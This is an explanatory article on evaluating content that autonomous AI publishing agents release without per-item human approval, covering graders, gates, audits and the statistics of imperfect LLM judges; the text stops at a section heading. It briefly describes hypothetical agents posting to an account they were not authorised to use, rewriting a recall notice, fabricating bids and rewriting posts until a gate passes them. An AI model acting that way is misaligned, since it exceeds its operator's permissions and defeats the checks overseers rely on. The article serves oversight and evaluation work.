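# Grading what autonomous AI agents publish when no human approves each item: brand fit, goal alignment and harm

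## What is being graded, and against what standard

A publishing agent is an AI system that decides what to produce and releases it without a person approving each item. An artifact is any one item it publishes, such as a social network post, an advertisement, an email to customers or an article. The operator is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent publishes. An evaluation suite is the set of checks that the operator or an outsider uses to judge whether the output is acceptable. Whoever builds the suite first has to decide what to grade and what would make a grade correct.

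Most of the cases come from marketing. In *Explaining AI marketing*, Rijo (2026) describes how marketers delegate to software by giving it an objective, a budget and some constraints, then letting it decide the details within them. Older systems chose audiences and set prices for advertising space. Newer ones write the text and create the images, and the newest also publish the result.

In an invented example, a shop that sells outdoor equipment has an agent that publishes 1,000 posts a week, with separate versions for each sport, region and social network. Nobody at the shop approves the posts individually. The owner has given the agent a budget, a style guide, the product catalogue and the logins to the shop's accounts. The agent's one objective, set by the owner, is to bring in new customers who come back for a second purchase.

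### Why operators stop approving each item

Reading the posts takes the most time. At two minutes each, checking 1,000 posts takes a little over 33 hours, most of an employee's week, and by then the agent has produced the next 1,000. CMOtech UK, reporting on a survey of marketers, suggested that the efficiency gains companies claim from AI may hide a growing amount of manual review. Operators are advised to cut that review. *How AI Agents Are Helping Companies Scale Their Marketing*, a contributor's opinion piece in Entrepreneur, recommends that marketers stop approving every step, supervise the system as a whole and intervene only on high-risk decisions.

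Some evidence suggests that people drift this way without being told to. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its models. Experienced users of its coding agent moved towards automatic approval, though they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. The comparison with publishing is limited, because a programmer can usually test code before anyone else depends on it, whereas a post can have readers within seconds.

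The best-documented case of direct publication is a narrow one, Google's text customization feature, which writes headlines and descriptions for search advertisements. It draws on the advertiser's existing ads, keywords and landing page (the page a click leads to). Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions* says these texts are "eligible to serve when generated", so an ad can run before anyone at the advertiser has seen its wording. The feature is now part of AI Max, Google's automation package for search campaigns, which Google says hundreds of thousands of advertisers use. PPC Land's *Google Ads broad match campaigns face AI Max auto-upgrade on September 1* (2026) reported that Google, in an email of August 5, 2026, said it would start moving campaigns on the older version of the feature into AI Max on September 1. The move leaves generated text switched off for campaigns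 that had not used it before, so the number of AI Max users does not show how many advertisers publish unread copy.

Other firms sell the approval step as a feature. In March 2026 WordPress.com began to let outside agents write and publish on its customers' sites, but The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) describes a design in which new posts start as drafts and the agent must ask for confirmation before each change. Speedrun AI Labs (2026) announced an "autonomous marketing agent", but one person approves everything it produces and a second handles publishing. Birdeye, a marketing software company, lets customers choose whether its agent saves drafts, sends posts for approval or publishes on its own. Approval is therefore a setting, and the word "autonomous" in a product announcement is a poor guide to whether a person approves each item.

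### Brand fit, goal alignment and harm

Brand fit is whether an artifact matches the operator's voice, claims, look and positioning. The operator has the final say. If a shop's owner has ruled out exclamation marks, a post with one is wrong, even if an outsider disagrees. Operators can write down part of this standard. For example, Google's text guidelines let them describe a tone of voice and list forbidden terms for machine-written ads, with a limit of 25 terms when Google first documented the feature. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Text Guidelines Rolling Out To All In AI Max* (2026) reported that the feature was reaching all advertisers in February.

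Much of the rest is taste. Two long-serving employees may disagree about whether a joke about wet socks sounds like the shop, without either being wrong. According to Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on a well-specified task. Checking for forbidden words meets that condition, unlike judging the sock joke. Some operators may not have a clear standard to hand over. In the survey that CMOtech UK covered, only 30% of marketers called their own brand voice genuinely unmistakable.

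Goal alignment is whether an artifact, or a run of them, serves the purpose the operator set. It is judged by what happens after publication, often much later. Suppose a shop wants returning customers, and someone finds it through a post in March, buys boots, and comes back for a jacket in May. Until May, the shop has only clicks and first orders, which may or may not lead to anything. The second purchase is better evidence that the post worked, but it isn't quite conclusive, because the customer might have found the shop without the post.

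In its guide, Anthropic separates an agent's transcript, the full record of its outputs and steps, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also describes a test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged that it had found a better solution for the user. The airline might have graded it differently. Goal alignment can therefore only be graded against a specific party's goals, which for a publishing agent are the operator's.

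It also needs a named outcome and a comparison. Google reports that campaigns with all of AI Max's features get 7% more conversions (sales or other actions that the advertiser counts) or 7% more conversion value than campaigns that use only its automatic matching of ads to searches, at a similar cost or return. PPC Land contrasts this with an analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns, which found roughly 35% less revenue per unit of advertising spend than with traditional keyword matching. The two results do not contradict each other, because Google's data exclude retailers and use a different baseline. Neither measures whether the outdoor shop's new customers come back.

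Harm is damage to readers, third parties or the public, including damage from false claims, whether or not the operator also suffers. These people are outside the arrangement between operator and agent, and the standard for judging harm also comes from outside it. Part of that standard comes from law and platform policy. For example, Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* instructs advertisers to keep their websites accurate, free of misleading content and compliant with the law and Google's rules. The rest depends on facts about products and people. Google also says it checks generated text for accuracy by making sure the text is based on the landing page. This is a sensible guard against invented claims, but it doesn't catch mistakes on the page itself. If a shop's website wrongly lists a cycling helmet as certified for climbing, an ad that repeats the claim would match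 its source but could still get someone hurt.

One invented post shows how far apart the criteria lie:

> Cold morning, hot coffee. The Larch stove lights first time at minus ten. £45 until Sunday.

Suppose every claim in the stove post is true and the owner likes its tone. If the agent adds "No need to leave the tent", the post still sounds like the shop and still wins new customers, but it encourages people to burn gas in an enclosed space, where carbon monoxide can kill them. If the agent instead writes the post in capitals, with six flame emojis and the words "INSANE DEAL", the post is safe and may sell just as well, but it would embarrass the owner. If the agent shows the original post only to existing customers, it sounds right, harms nobody and sells forty stoves, but it fails its objective because none of the buyers is new. A grader that sees only the text can't detect that failure.

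Descript, whose agent edits video, uses a similar division. Anthropic reports that the company built its evaluations around three demands, "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". Descript's customers give the instructions and see the result first, whereas readers of the stove post gave no instructions and can't check it before it is published. This affects how the scores should be combined. Anthropic describes a weighted total, a rule that every grader must pass, and mixtures of the two. Under a weighted total, a post that creates a carbon monoxide hazard can still pass if it scores well enough on voice.

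### Graders, gates and audits

A grader is anything that scores artifacts, or accepts or rejects them. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. For published content, it helps to divide models into classifiers and LLM judges. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to return a category or a probability. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade artifacts against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria with a scale. Anthropic puts A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, under human graders. Audience behaviour is better treated as a separate category, because a reader who scrolls past a post is not applying anyone's criteria.

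| Grader | A use in the outdoor shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Compares the price in the post with the catalogue | Misses wording that nobody anticipated |
| Classifier | Flags abusive or sexual text | Covers only the categories in its training data |
| LLM judge | Scores the post's tone against the style guide | Can vary between runs; needs calibration against people |
| Audience behaviour | Counts second purchases by new customers | Comes late; a false claim can sell well |
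| Human auditor | Checks safety advice about stoves | Slow and expensive |

All of these graders, including the human auditor, make errors, so a verdict is evidence about an artifact, not proof. Audience clicks are also only a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and people click on things that annoy them.

Grading can happen before publication, as a gate, or afterwards, as an audit. An artifact must pass the gate to be published, so a gate protects every reader. It has to check all 1,000 posts quickly, which in practice means using rules, classifiers and LLM judges. There is no audience behaviour to measure before publication, so a gate can at most use a model's prediction of it. An audit comes too late for a reader who has already bought the stove and lit it inside the tent, but it can take longer, use human graders and wait for sales figures. If an audit finds a problem, the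 post can be corrected or removed.

Google's feature has both a gate and an audit. Generated text runs only if it passes the accuracy check and Google predicts that it will perform better than the advertiser's own lines. In the audit, the texts are reviewed automatically at least every 48 hours, and the advertiser can read them in a report and remove any that do not suit. According to Google, the system also removes a text automatically when it rates the performance as low or when the source page changes. Neither rule would remove an accurate headline that draws plenty of clicks but has the wrong voice, so somebody at the company has to notice it unless the operator has written a guideline that covers it.

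People can therefore still read some artifacts even when nobody approves each one. The shop can have its gate hold back any post that mentions fuel, avalanches or children until a person has looked at it. It can also draw an audit sample, a small and deliberately chosen set of artifacts that people read to estimate the quality of the rest. Fifty posts at two minutes each take an hour and forty minutes. The shop needs both kinds of reading, because a person who reads only the posts that some grader flagged as suspicious learns nothing about the bad posts that every grader let through.

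### The artifact, the stream and the action

So far the unit has been the single post, but some faults show only across many posts. The startup Andon Labs gave four AI models a radio station each and let them run for months. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) reported that the models broadcast, answered calls and replied to posts on X without human intervention. Google's Gemini took up the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest". According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the phrase reached 229 uses a day and appeared in 99% of the station's broadcasts for 84 days in a row. On another station, xAI's Grok repeated the same weather message every three minutes, or about 480 times a day, also for 84 days. A grader who heard any one of those segments alone might have found it a little odd and passed it.

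The stream is the whole run of artifacts, and grading it takes different checks: counts of repeated phrases, comparisons of claims across posts, and a record of past prices. Repetition mostly affects brand fit, but contradictions can do harm. If the shop's agent calls a jacket fully waterproof on Monday and advises readers on Thursday to keep it out of heavy rain, at least one post is misleading, and a grader can't tell which from the posts alone. "Last chance at this price" is false once it has appeared ten weeks running, even though it looks unremarkable in any single post. Goal alignment also usually has to be graded across the stream, because a second purchase can rarely be traced to a single post.

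The actions behind the artifact also need grading. Suppose the shop's owner volunteers for a mountain rescue charity, and the logins on the shop's computer also give access to the charity's account. The agent posts the stove advertisement there. The text is true, safe and in the shop's voice, so every grader that looks only at the text will pass it, even though the agent had no right to post on that account.

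To catch this, a grader has to examine the transcript, especially the tool calls, which are the commands an agent uses to act on other software. An example test for a customer service agent in Anthropic's guide checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to 100 or less. The shop could likewise check that each post went to an account on an approved list and that each discount stayed within the owner's limit. Advertising standards have begun to deal with faults of this type, which can't be seen in the finished advertisement. In July 2026 IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, released a version of its protocols for advertising agents with a new field for the origin of a price. Rijo reports that the field was meant to stop buying agents from fabricating bids when they lacked real market data.

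Permissions prevent some of these faults. According to The Next Web, an agent with the Contributor role on WordPress.com can draft posts but not publish them, and the site's activity log records every action. But roles are broad. A shop that makes its agent an Editor so it can keep prices up to date also lets it edit last year's recall notice for a faulty harness. If the agent rewrites that notice in a more cheerful tone, a brand-fit check may well score the new version higher than the original. An auditor would learn from the log that the agent had changed it.

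## What an imperfect grader's scores can show

Suppose the outdoor shop uses a single LLM judge to decide which posts to publish, and in one week the judge rejects 118 of the 1,000 posts. The owner wants to know how many posts were unacceptable and how many of those reached readers. She can't tell from the rejection count alone, because the judge rejected some acceptable posts and let through some unacceptable ones.

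Interpreting the grader's rejections requires three rates. The base rate, b, is the share of all posts that are unacceptable. The catch rate, c, is the share of unacceptable posts that the grader rejects. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of acceptable posts that it rejects. In all three, a post is acceptable or unacceptable according to its reference label, the human verdict the shop uses to check the grader.

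### Why agreement misleads when bad posts are rare

Let the base rate be 3%, the catch rate 70% and the false alarm rate 10%. The week's output then divides like this:

| | Judge rejects | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable posts | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Acceptable posts | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

The gate cuts the number of bad posts that readers see from 30 to 9, but it also holds back 97 good ones. An employee who reads the rejected posts will find that more than four in five were acceptable, and may well conclude that the judge is too strict.

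The judge agrees with the reference labels on 894 posts, or 89.4%. A grader that accepts every post would agree on 97% and catch no bad ones. When bad posts are rare, agreement mostly measures how often a grader accepts posts.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reference labels reject 3% of posts and the judge rejects 11.8%. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, they would agree on 85.9% of posts, nearly all of them acceptances. Kappa is therefore (0.894 − 0.859) / (1 − 0.859), or about 0.25, compared with zero for the grader that accepts everything.

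Kappa also depends on the base rate. With the same judge, kappa rises to 0.61 if 30% of posts are bad and falls to 0.10 if only 1% are. A company that finds a kappa of 0.6 for tone and 0.1 for safety can't conclude that the judge grades tone better, because posts with the wrong tone may be more common than dangerous ones.

*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the researchers marked AI models' answers to ten open-ended questions from a Japanese school mathematics test. They agreed on 70% of the answers for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but kappa was 0.00 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-4o. The published figures imply that one marker accepted all ten of GPT-5's answers and the other accepted seven, so their agreement was no better than chance. GPT-4o's marks were closer to an even split,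 so less agreement was expected by chance and kappa was higher. Ten answers is a very small sample, but the same arithmetic applies at any size.

Youden's J does not change with the base rate. For this judge it is c − f, or 0.6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses J to flag judges too weak to trust. But J gives a point of catch rate the same weight as a point of false alarm rate. In the shop, one point of false alarm rate is about ten good posts a week, while one point of catch rate is a third of a bad post. The owner needs to see both rates separately to decide how many jacket posts are worth withholding to keep one carbon monoxide hazard from being published.

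### Working back from the rejection rate

If the shop knows c and f, it can estimate the base rate without reading every post. The judge rejects a share c of the bad posts and a share f of the others, so the overall rejection rate r is

r = bc + (1 − b)f

and therefore

b = (r − f) / (c − f)

With the shop's numbers, (0.118 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) gives 0.03. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges to estimate the share of correct answers, θ, which corresponds to 1 − b. The paper's q₀ is c, its q₁ is 1 − f, and its p̂ is 1 − r. With those substitutions, its formula is the one above.

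The correction matters a good deal here because the raw rejection rate is nearly four times the true share of bad posts. For this judge, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 25% of posts are bad and too low when more than 25% are. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark for power-seeking by frontier AI models, also applies the correction to the share of runs that its LLM judge flags.

The shop doesn't know c and f, of course. It has to estimate them from a calibration set, a batch of posts that both a person and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for errors in all three inputs. With n posts graded only by the judge, and a calibration set of m₁ bad and m₂ acceptable posts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

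[ r(1 − r)/n + b²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − b)²f(1 − f)/m₂ ] / (c − f)²

The published interval also adjusts slightly for small samples. Lee and colleagues tested it on a simulated judge that happens to have the same error rates as the shop's, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels, 100 of each kind. Over 10,000 repetitions, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did.

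A valid interval can still be too wide to use. With that calibration set, the shop's estimate of 3% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the owner learns only that between 0% and 13% of the posts are bad. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, because almost every post is acceptable and a small error in that rate applies to all the acceptable posts. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget, the shop would therefore label a little over four acceptable posts for every bad one.

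### When the correction fails

The formula divides by c − f, so errors in the rejection rate have a larger effect when that difference is small. For the shop's judge, an error of one point in the rejection rate moves the estimate by 1.7 points. For a judge that catches 20% of bad posts and rejects 10% of good ones, the same error moves it by ten points. If c equals f, the judge rejects good and bad posts at the same rate, and the base rate cannot be calculated from its rejection rate.

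The estimate can also be wrong if the judge was calibrated on posts unlike the live ones. Suppose the judge's false alarm rate was 10% on last winter's posts but is 12% on the summer ones, because it wrongly rejects jokes about sunburn. The rejection rate rises to 13.7%. The formula still uses the old 10%, so it doubles its estimate of bad posts to 6.2%, even though the posts are no worse. If the false alarm rate falls to 8% instead, the estimate drops slightly below zero.

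Fiedler found this kind of failure in real data when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one shared set of error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). This happened because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

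In that case, the two values of J showed that there was a problem. They didn't on mathematics, where the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was within its margin of error, yet the shared correction still produced a clear but false gap between the models. Fiedler therefore treats these checks as warnings, not as tests that an evaluation can pass.

An operator is in the same position whenever it changes the model behind its agent and asks whether the new one writes better posts. The judge may grade the new model's style more harshly or more kindly than the old one's, and old calibration labels can't show whether it does. All these methods also treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that any disagreement between people has already been settled, as Lee and colleagues state. For posts such as a joke about wet socks, the catch rate therefore depends on which employee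 did the labelling.

### What it costs to learn the catch rate

The catch rate is harder to estimate than the false alarm rate because bad posts are scarce. If someone at the shop labels 1,000 posts chosen at random, about 970 will be acceptable and only about 30 will be bad. The 970 acceptable posts are enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within two points. If the judge catches 21 of the 30 bad ones, its estimated catch rate is 70%, but the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 54% or as high as 86%.

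To cut that margin to five points, the shop would need about 320 bad posts, and finding that many would mean reading nearly 11,000 posts chosen at random. At two minutes each, that would take about 360 hours.

Each shortcut has a limitation. The rejected pile has many bad posts, but only the ones the judge caught. An employee could write bad posts on purpose to test the judge, but the agent's own mistakes may look quite different from those people invent. A sample can also deliberately include a larger share of some kinds of post than others, provided the calculation corrects for it.

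### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

After labelling 1,000 random posts, the shop could estimate its rate of bad posts from those labels alone. Thirty bad posts in 1,000 gives an estimate of 3%, with a margin of about 1.1 points. But this would waste the judge's grades, which cover every post the shop has published.

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for combining a judge's verdicts with human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version for yes-or-no verdicts. It estimates the share of bad posts as the judge's rejection rate over all posts, minus the amount by which the judge over-rejects on the posts that a person has also labelled. For example, suppose the judge rejects 11.8% of all posts. In a random sample of 200, it rejects 24 and a person finds 6 bad. The judge has over-rejected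 by nine percentage points, so the estimate is 2.8%. The shop does not need to estimate c or f.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much the judge should count:

b = (share bad among labelled posts) + λ × (rejection rate overall − rejection rate among labelled posts)

If λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. If λ is one, the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference. In between, the judge's verdicts help correct for chance differences in which posts were labelled. If the judge rejects more of the labelled sample than usual, that sample probably contains more bad posts too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The best value of λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the person's.

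The table uses the variance formulas in the two papers to make a direct comparison. It gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the shop's judge with 1,000 random human labels and a very large number of automatic verdicts.

| Method | Margin if 3% of posts are bad | Margin if 30% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference (λ = 1) | 1.9 | 2.5 |
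| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The judge adds almost nothing to the estimate when faults are rare. At a base rate of 3%, unlimited free verdicts from the judge improve the estimate about as much as adding 110 human labels to the original 1,000, and two of the three methods that use the judge give worse estimates than the human labels alone. At a base rate of 30%, the verdicts help about as much as 600 extra labels. An LLM judge with the same error rates on both faults can therefore help measure a common one, such as missing the brand's tone, but be nearly useless for measuring a rare one, such as endangering someone.

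Lee and colleagues reached a similar result by experiment. They estimated the error rates of seven current LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labelling alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a judge improves on human labelling depends on the task as well as the judge.

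Researchers disagree about which method to prefer. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that it gives wrong estimates when the base rate in the calibration set differs from the live one, whereas Rogan–Gladen stays correct as long as the judge's error rates on good posts and on bad posts haven't changed. They are right, but Fiedler's biology example shows how badly Rogan–Gladen can fail when those error rates do change.

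For a publishing agent, a fairly simple solution is to keep labelling random posts from the current stream. Random sampling makes the labelled posts resemble the live ones, so the shop doesn't have to assume that they do. PPI++ is also less affected by a poor judge, because λ moves towards zero and the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. Labelling fifty posts a week gives 1,000 labels in twenty weeks, but they can be combined into one estimate only if the base rate stays stable over that time.

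### Harms too rare to appear in an audit

Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen published posts and finds none dangerous. The agent may still publish dangerous posts. If a share b of its posts is dangerous, the chance of drawing n clean ones is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for b gives an upper limit of about 3/n. For 300 clean posts, the limit is about 1%, or ten dangerous posts in every 1,000.

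Of the 882 posts the shop's gate lets through, nine are bad, a rate of about 1%. An auditor who read 300 published posts would have about a 5% chance of finding no bad ones. With 50 posts, that chance would be about 60%.

The upper limit on the rate of dangerous posts falls slowly as the auditor reads more clean ones. Ruling out more than one dangerous post per 1,000 takes 3,000 clean posts, or 100 hours of reading. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 156,000, which is three years of the shop's output. These figures hold only if the auditor catches every dangerous post. If the auditor recognises only 70% of them, 300 clean verdicts rule out only rates above 14 per 1,000.

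*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to learn about rare failures before they occur. Because a model's output is partly random, a request that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one in one attempt out of 5,000. The paper calls that chance the request's elicitation probability, and it is informative even when no harmful answer has yet appeared.

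The method measures this probability for every request in a small test and keeps the ten highest values. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest values tend to rise in a straight line as the number of requests grows. The researchers fit a line to those ten and extend it to forecast how bad the worst request will be among, say, 100 times as many. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The worrying errors are forecasts that are too low, which happened for the worst request in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler statistical model.

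Small probabilities also add up when an agent publishes continuously. If each post has a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous, the shop has about a 10% chance of publishing at least one dangerous post in a week and a more than 99% chance over a year.

The shop could try something similar by having its agent write each of 900 assignments many times in a closed test account and looking for the assignments that go wrong most often. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the live ones come from the same source, so a forecast from spring assignments would be of little use for the first week of avalanche season. They also mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which avoided the grading problem. The shop would have to grade each draft, and a judge with a 10% false alarm rate can't measure an event that happens once in 10,000 drafts, because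 false alarms would outnumber real cases by about a thousand to one.

Later work reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to build an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations, sample from that version, and reweight the results to fit the original. With 500 samples, this method estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful output. An operator that rents a model over the internet normally can't access its activations, so this is a tool for developers.

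OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating realistic use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even this simulation loses resolution once events become rare enough. An operator with a finished stream of posts and one auditor still needs the 3/n rule.

### Letting the grader pass hard cases to a person

So far the judge has had to grade every post. With selective grading, it grades only the posts it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. This suits the shop because most posts about socks are easy to grade.

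*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turned this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. The operator picks a target, such as the judge agreeing with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides. Using a calibration set with human labels, the procedure starts at the strictest confidence threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step it computes an upper limit on the judge's error rate among the cases the judge would decide, and it stops before that limit exceeds the error rate the target allows. The target will then hold on new cases with a probability the operator also chooses, which was 90% in the experiments.

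The upper limit matters because a threshold picked only for reaching 90% on the calibration set may have done so by luck. When the researchers picked thresholds this way for GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, it met the target on new data in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits. Their own procedure, which started with cheaper judges and moved to GPT-4 when those had low confidence, met it in 90.8%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) is about this problem of choosing a threshold and evaluating it on the same data.

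A judge also needs a sensible measure of its confidence. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence worked badly because the levels it gave were too high. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model examples of different people's preferences, had it imitate each person in turn, and used the agreement among the imitations as the measure of confidence. People also agreed less with each other on the cases that the model then declined to decide.

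The judges reach this reliability by leaving some cases undecided. On Chatbot Arena data, with a target of 85% agreement, they decided 63% of cases. If the same share held for the shop, it would still need a person to read about 370 posts a week, which would take about twelve hours instead of 33.

A worse problem is that when bad posts are rare, a judge can meet the guarantee without catching any of them. A judge that accepts every post with full confidence agrees with the reference labels 97% of the time. It would satisfy a 90% guarantee, never send a post to a person, and publish all thirty bad posts. The shop instead needs a guarantee that no more than 1% of the posts the judge passes on its own are bad. The same upper limit can support this guarantee, but by the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires about 300 labelled posts that the judge would have passed, none of them bad. If one of them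 is bad, the requirement rises to about 475.

More recent papers extend the method. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) covers verdicts on single answers, which are closer to a gate's decisions than choices between two answers are. When the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web before passing the case to a person. Searching could help check a factual claim, such as a helmet's certification, but would probably do little to help judge a joke. *SCOPE* (2026) covers pairwise comparisons and keeps the error rate among accepted judgements below a chosen level.

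All these guarantees depend on the calibration data resembling the live data. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) states that one widely used version requires that the measured loss never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and that the calibration and live cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. *Trust or Escalate* makes the somewhat stronger assumption that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as the live ones. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) cautions that such results are not "absolute correctness certificates".

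Jung and colleagues tested one departure from their assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The guarantee still held more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for a shop that switches to a similar model. It is less reassuring if an agent sees which posts the gate rejects and rewrites them until they pass, because the posts that reach the judge then depend on its earlier verdicts. The safe course is to recalibrate after any such change, and 500 new labels, the number used in the main experiments, would take someone at the shop nearly 17 hours.

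## Studies comparing graders with people on brand fit

Measuring a grader's catch rate for brand fit requires first turning brand fit into questions the grader can answer. Operators do this in several ways, from lists of banned words to image models that try to name the brand in a picture. Each covers only part of what the outdoor shop's owner means when she says a post doesn't sound like her shop.

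### Turning a brand into checks

Rules are the simplest method. The shop can ban the word "cheap", limit headlines to 30 characters and forbid "waterproof" for products the catalogue lists as water-resistant. A rule gives the same result every time and never misses an exact match. But the ban on "cheap" also rejects "Cheap tents leak", which the owner might like, and accepts "easy on the wallet", which means much the same as "cheap".

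An operator can also measure how closely a new text resembles text it has already approved. Simple measures compare punctuation or how often two texts use common words such as "the" and "but". LUAR, a neural network trained on millions of Reddit posts, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person have similar lists. Such measures can detect a drift in style that no rule covers, but they can't detect a false claim or predict whether the owner would like a joke.

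In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026), an independent researcher, tested LUAR and two other measures on texts that the open-weight model Qwen 3 wrote in imitation of 50 bloggers. LUAR similarity averaged 0.76 between two sets of five posts by the same blogger and 0.63 between sets by different bloggers. The imitations scored about 0.50 against the blogger they imitated, so by this measure they were less like that blogger's posts than other bloggers' posts were. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that language models struggle to imitate the style of ordinary writers.

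If the shop's owner sets the passing score by comparing posts her employees wrote, LUAR may therefore give failing scores to nearly everything the agent writes, good or bad. She would do better to compare new posts with earlier ones by the agent that she approved, because LUAR was good at telling imitations of one blogger from imitations of another. She would also need several posts at a time. LUAR scored a same-blogger pair higher than a different-blogger pair 76% of the time with one post on each side, and 96% of the time with five. It is therefore better suited to auditing batches of published posts than to checking each post before publication. None of these tests covered a brand, whose voice may be the work of several employees.

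An LLM judge can apply criteria that are hard to write as rules, such as "confident but never boastful". Examples of posts that passed and failed make the rubric more useful. Adobe sells a similar check, which gives content a brand alignment score based on the customer's guidelines and recommends corrections. In its description of the check, Adobe gives no error rates and advises customers to combine automated checks with human review.

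A poor rubric can make a grader's scores misleading. Sawant had a judge, GLM-4 32B, read ten posts by a blogger, list five distinctive traits and then look for them in other texts. The judge found 43% of the traits in the blogger's own posts and 54% in imitations that Qwen 3 wrote from a style profile, which it had drawn up from the blogger's posts in much the same way. The imitations probably scored higher because the profile and the rubric picked out the same kinds of trait. When Sawant repeated the trait extraction for ten bloggers, the lists had little in common from one run to the next.

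The same judge also classified whether a text and one of the blogger's posts could be by the same person. The result was yes for 30% of the blogger's genuine posts and 36% of the most successful imitations. Across all 1,000 generated texts, the trait score, LUAR and a comparison of common words were almost uncorrelated, so they can't all be good measures of a blogger's style. An owner who asks a model to derive a rubric from old posts should at least edit the rubric herself and then keep it fixed.

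Written guidelines give a judge more specific criteria to apply. *CompliBench* (2026) tests whether judges can detect customer service replies that break an operator's guidelines. A human expert agreed with one judge on 95 of 100 replies, but the judge had passed all of them, because the researchers' system rewrote any reply that failed until it passed. The 95% is therefore the share of passed replies that the expert also found compliant, and it doesn't measure how many violations the judge would catch. Agreement was 84% for a second judge, which checked replies that the system had altered to break a guideline.

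Images need other checks. *DOGS* (2026), a study of logo generation, uses CLIP, a model that converts images into comparable lists of numbers. The study measures how much a generated logo resembles a brand's real logo, then subtracts its resemblance to another brand's logo, chosen at random. Without the subtraction, almost any neat symbol on a plain background might score fairly well. The study uses this measure to find copied trademarks, but the shop could use it to check whether a picture looks more like its own brand than like another.

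Another approach tests whether an image model can recognise the brand. In *Creative Product Design under Brand Image Constraints*, Onishi, Makino and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro redesigned versions of 50 products and counted how often it identified them correctly. The researchers work at Toyota's central research laboratory and were testing their own design system. They deliberately measured recognition instead of compliance with design rules, and they didn't compare the model's answers with people's. Recognition was high for drinks bottles and car makers' logos, which they attributed to strong cues such as product names. An advertisement with the right name in the wrong typeface could therefore pass. Image models also sometimes name a brand without enough visual evidence, and *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) measured how often this happens. A more basic problem for a small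 outdoor shop is that its brand probably wasn't in the model's training data.

### Amazon's test on 150,000 advertisements

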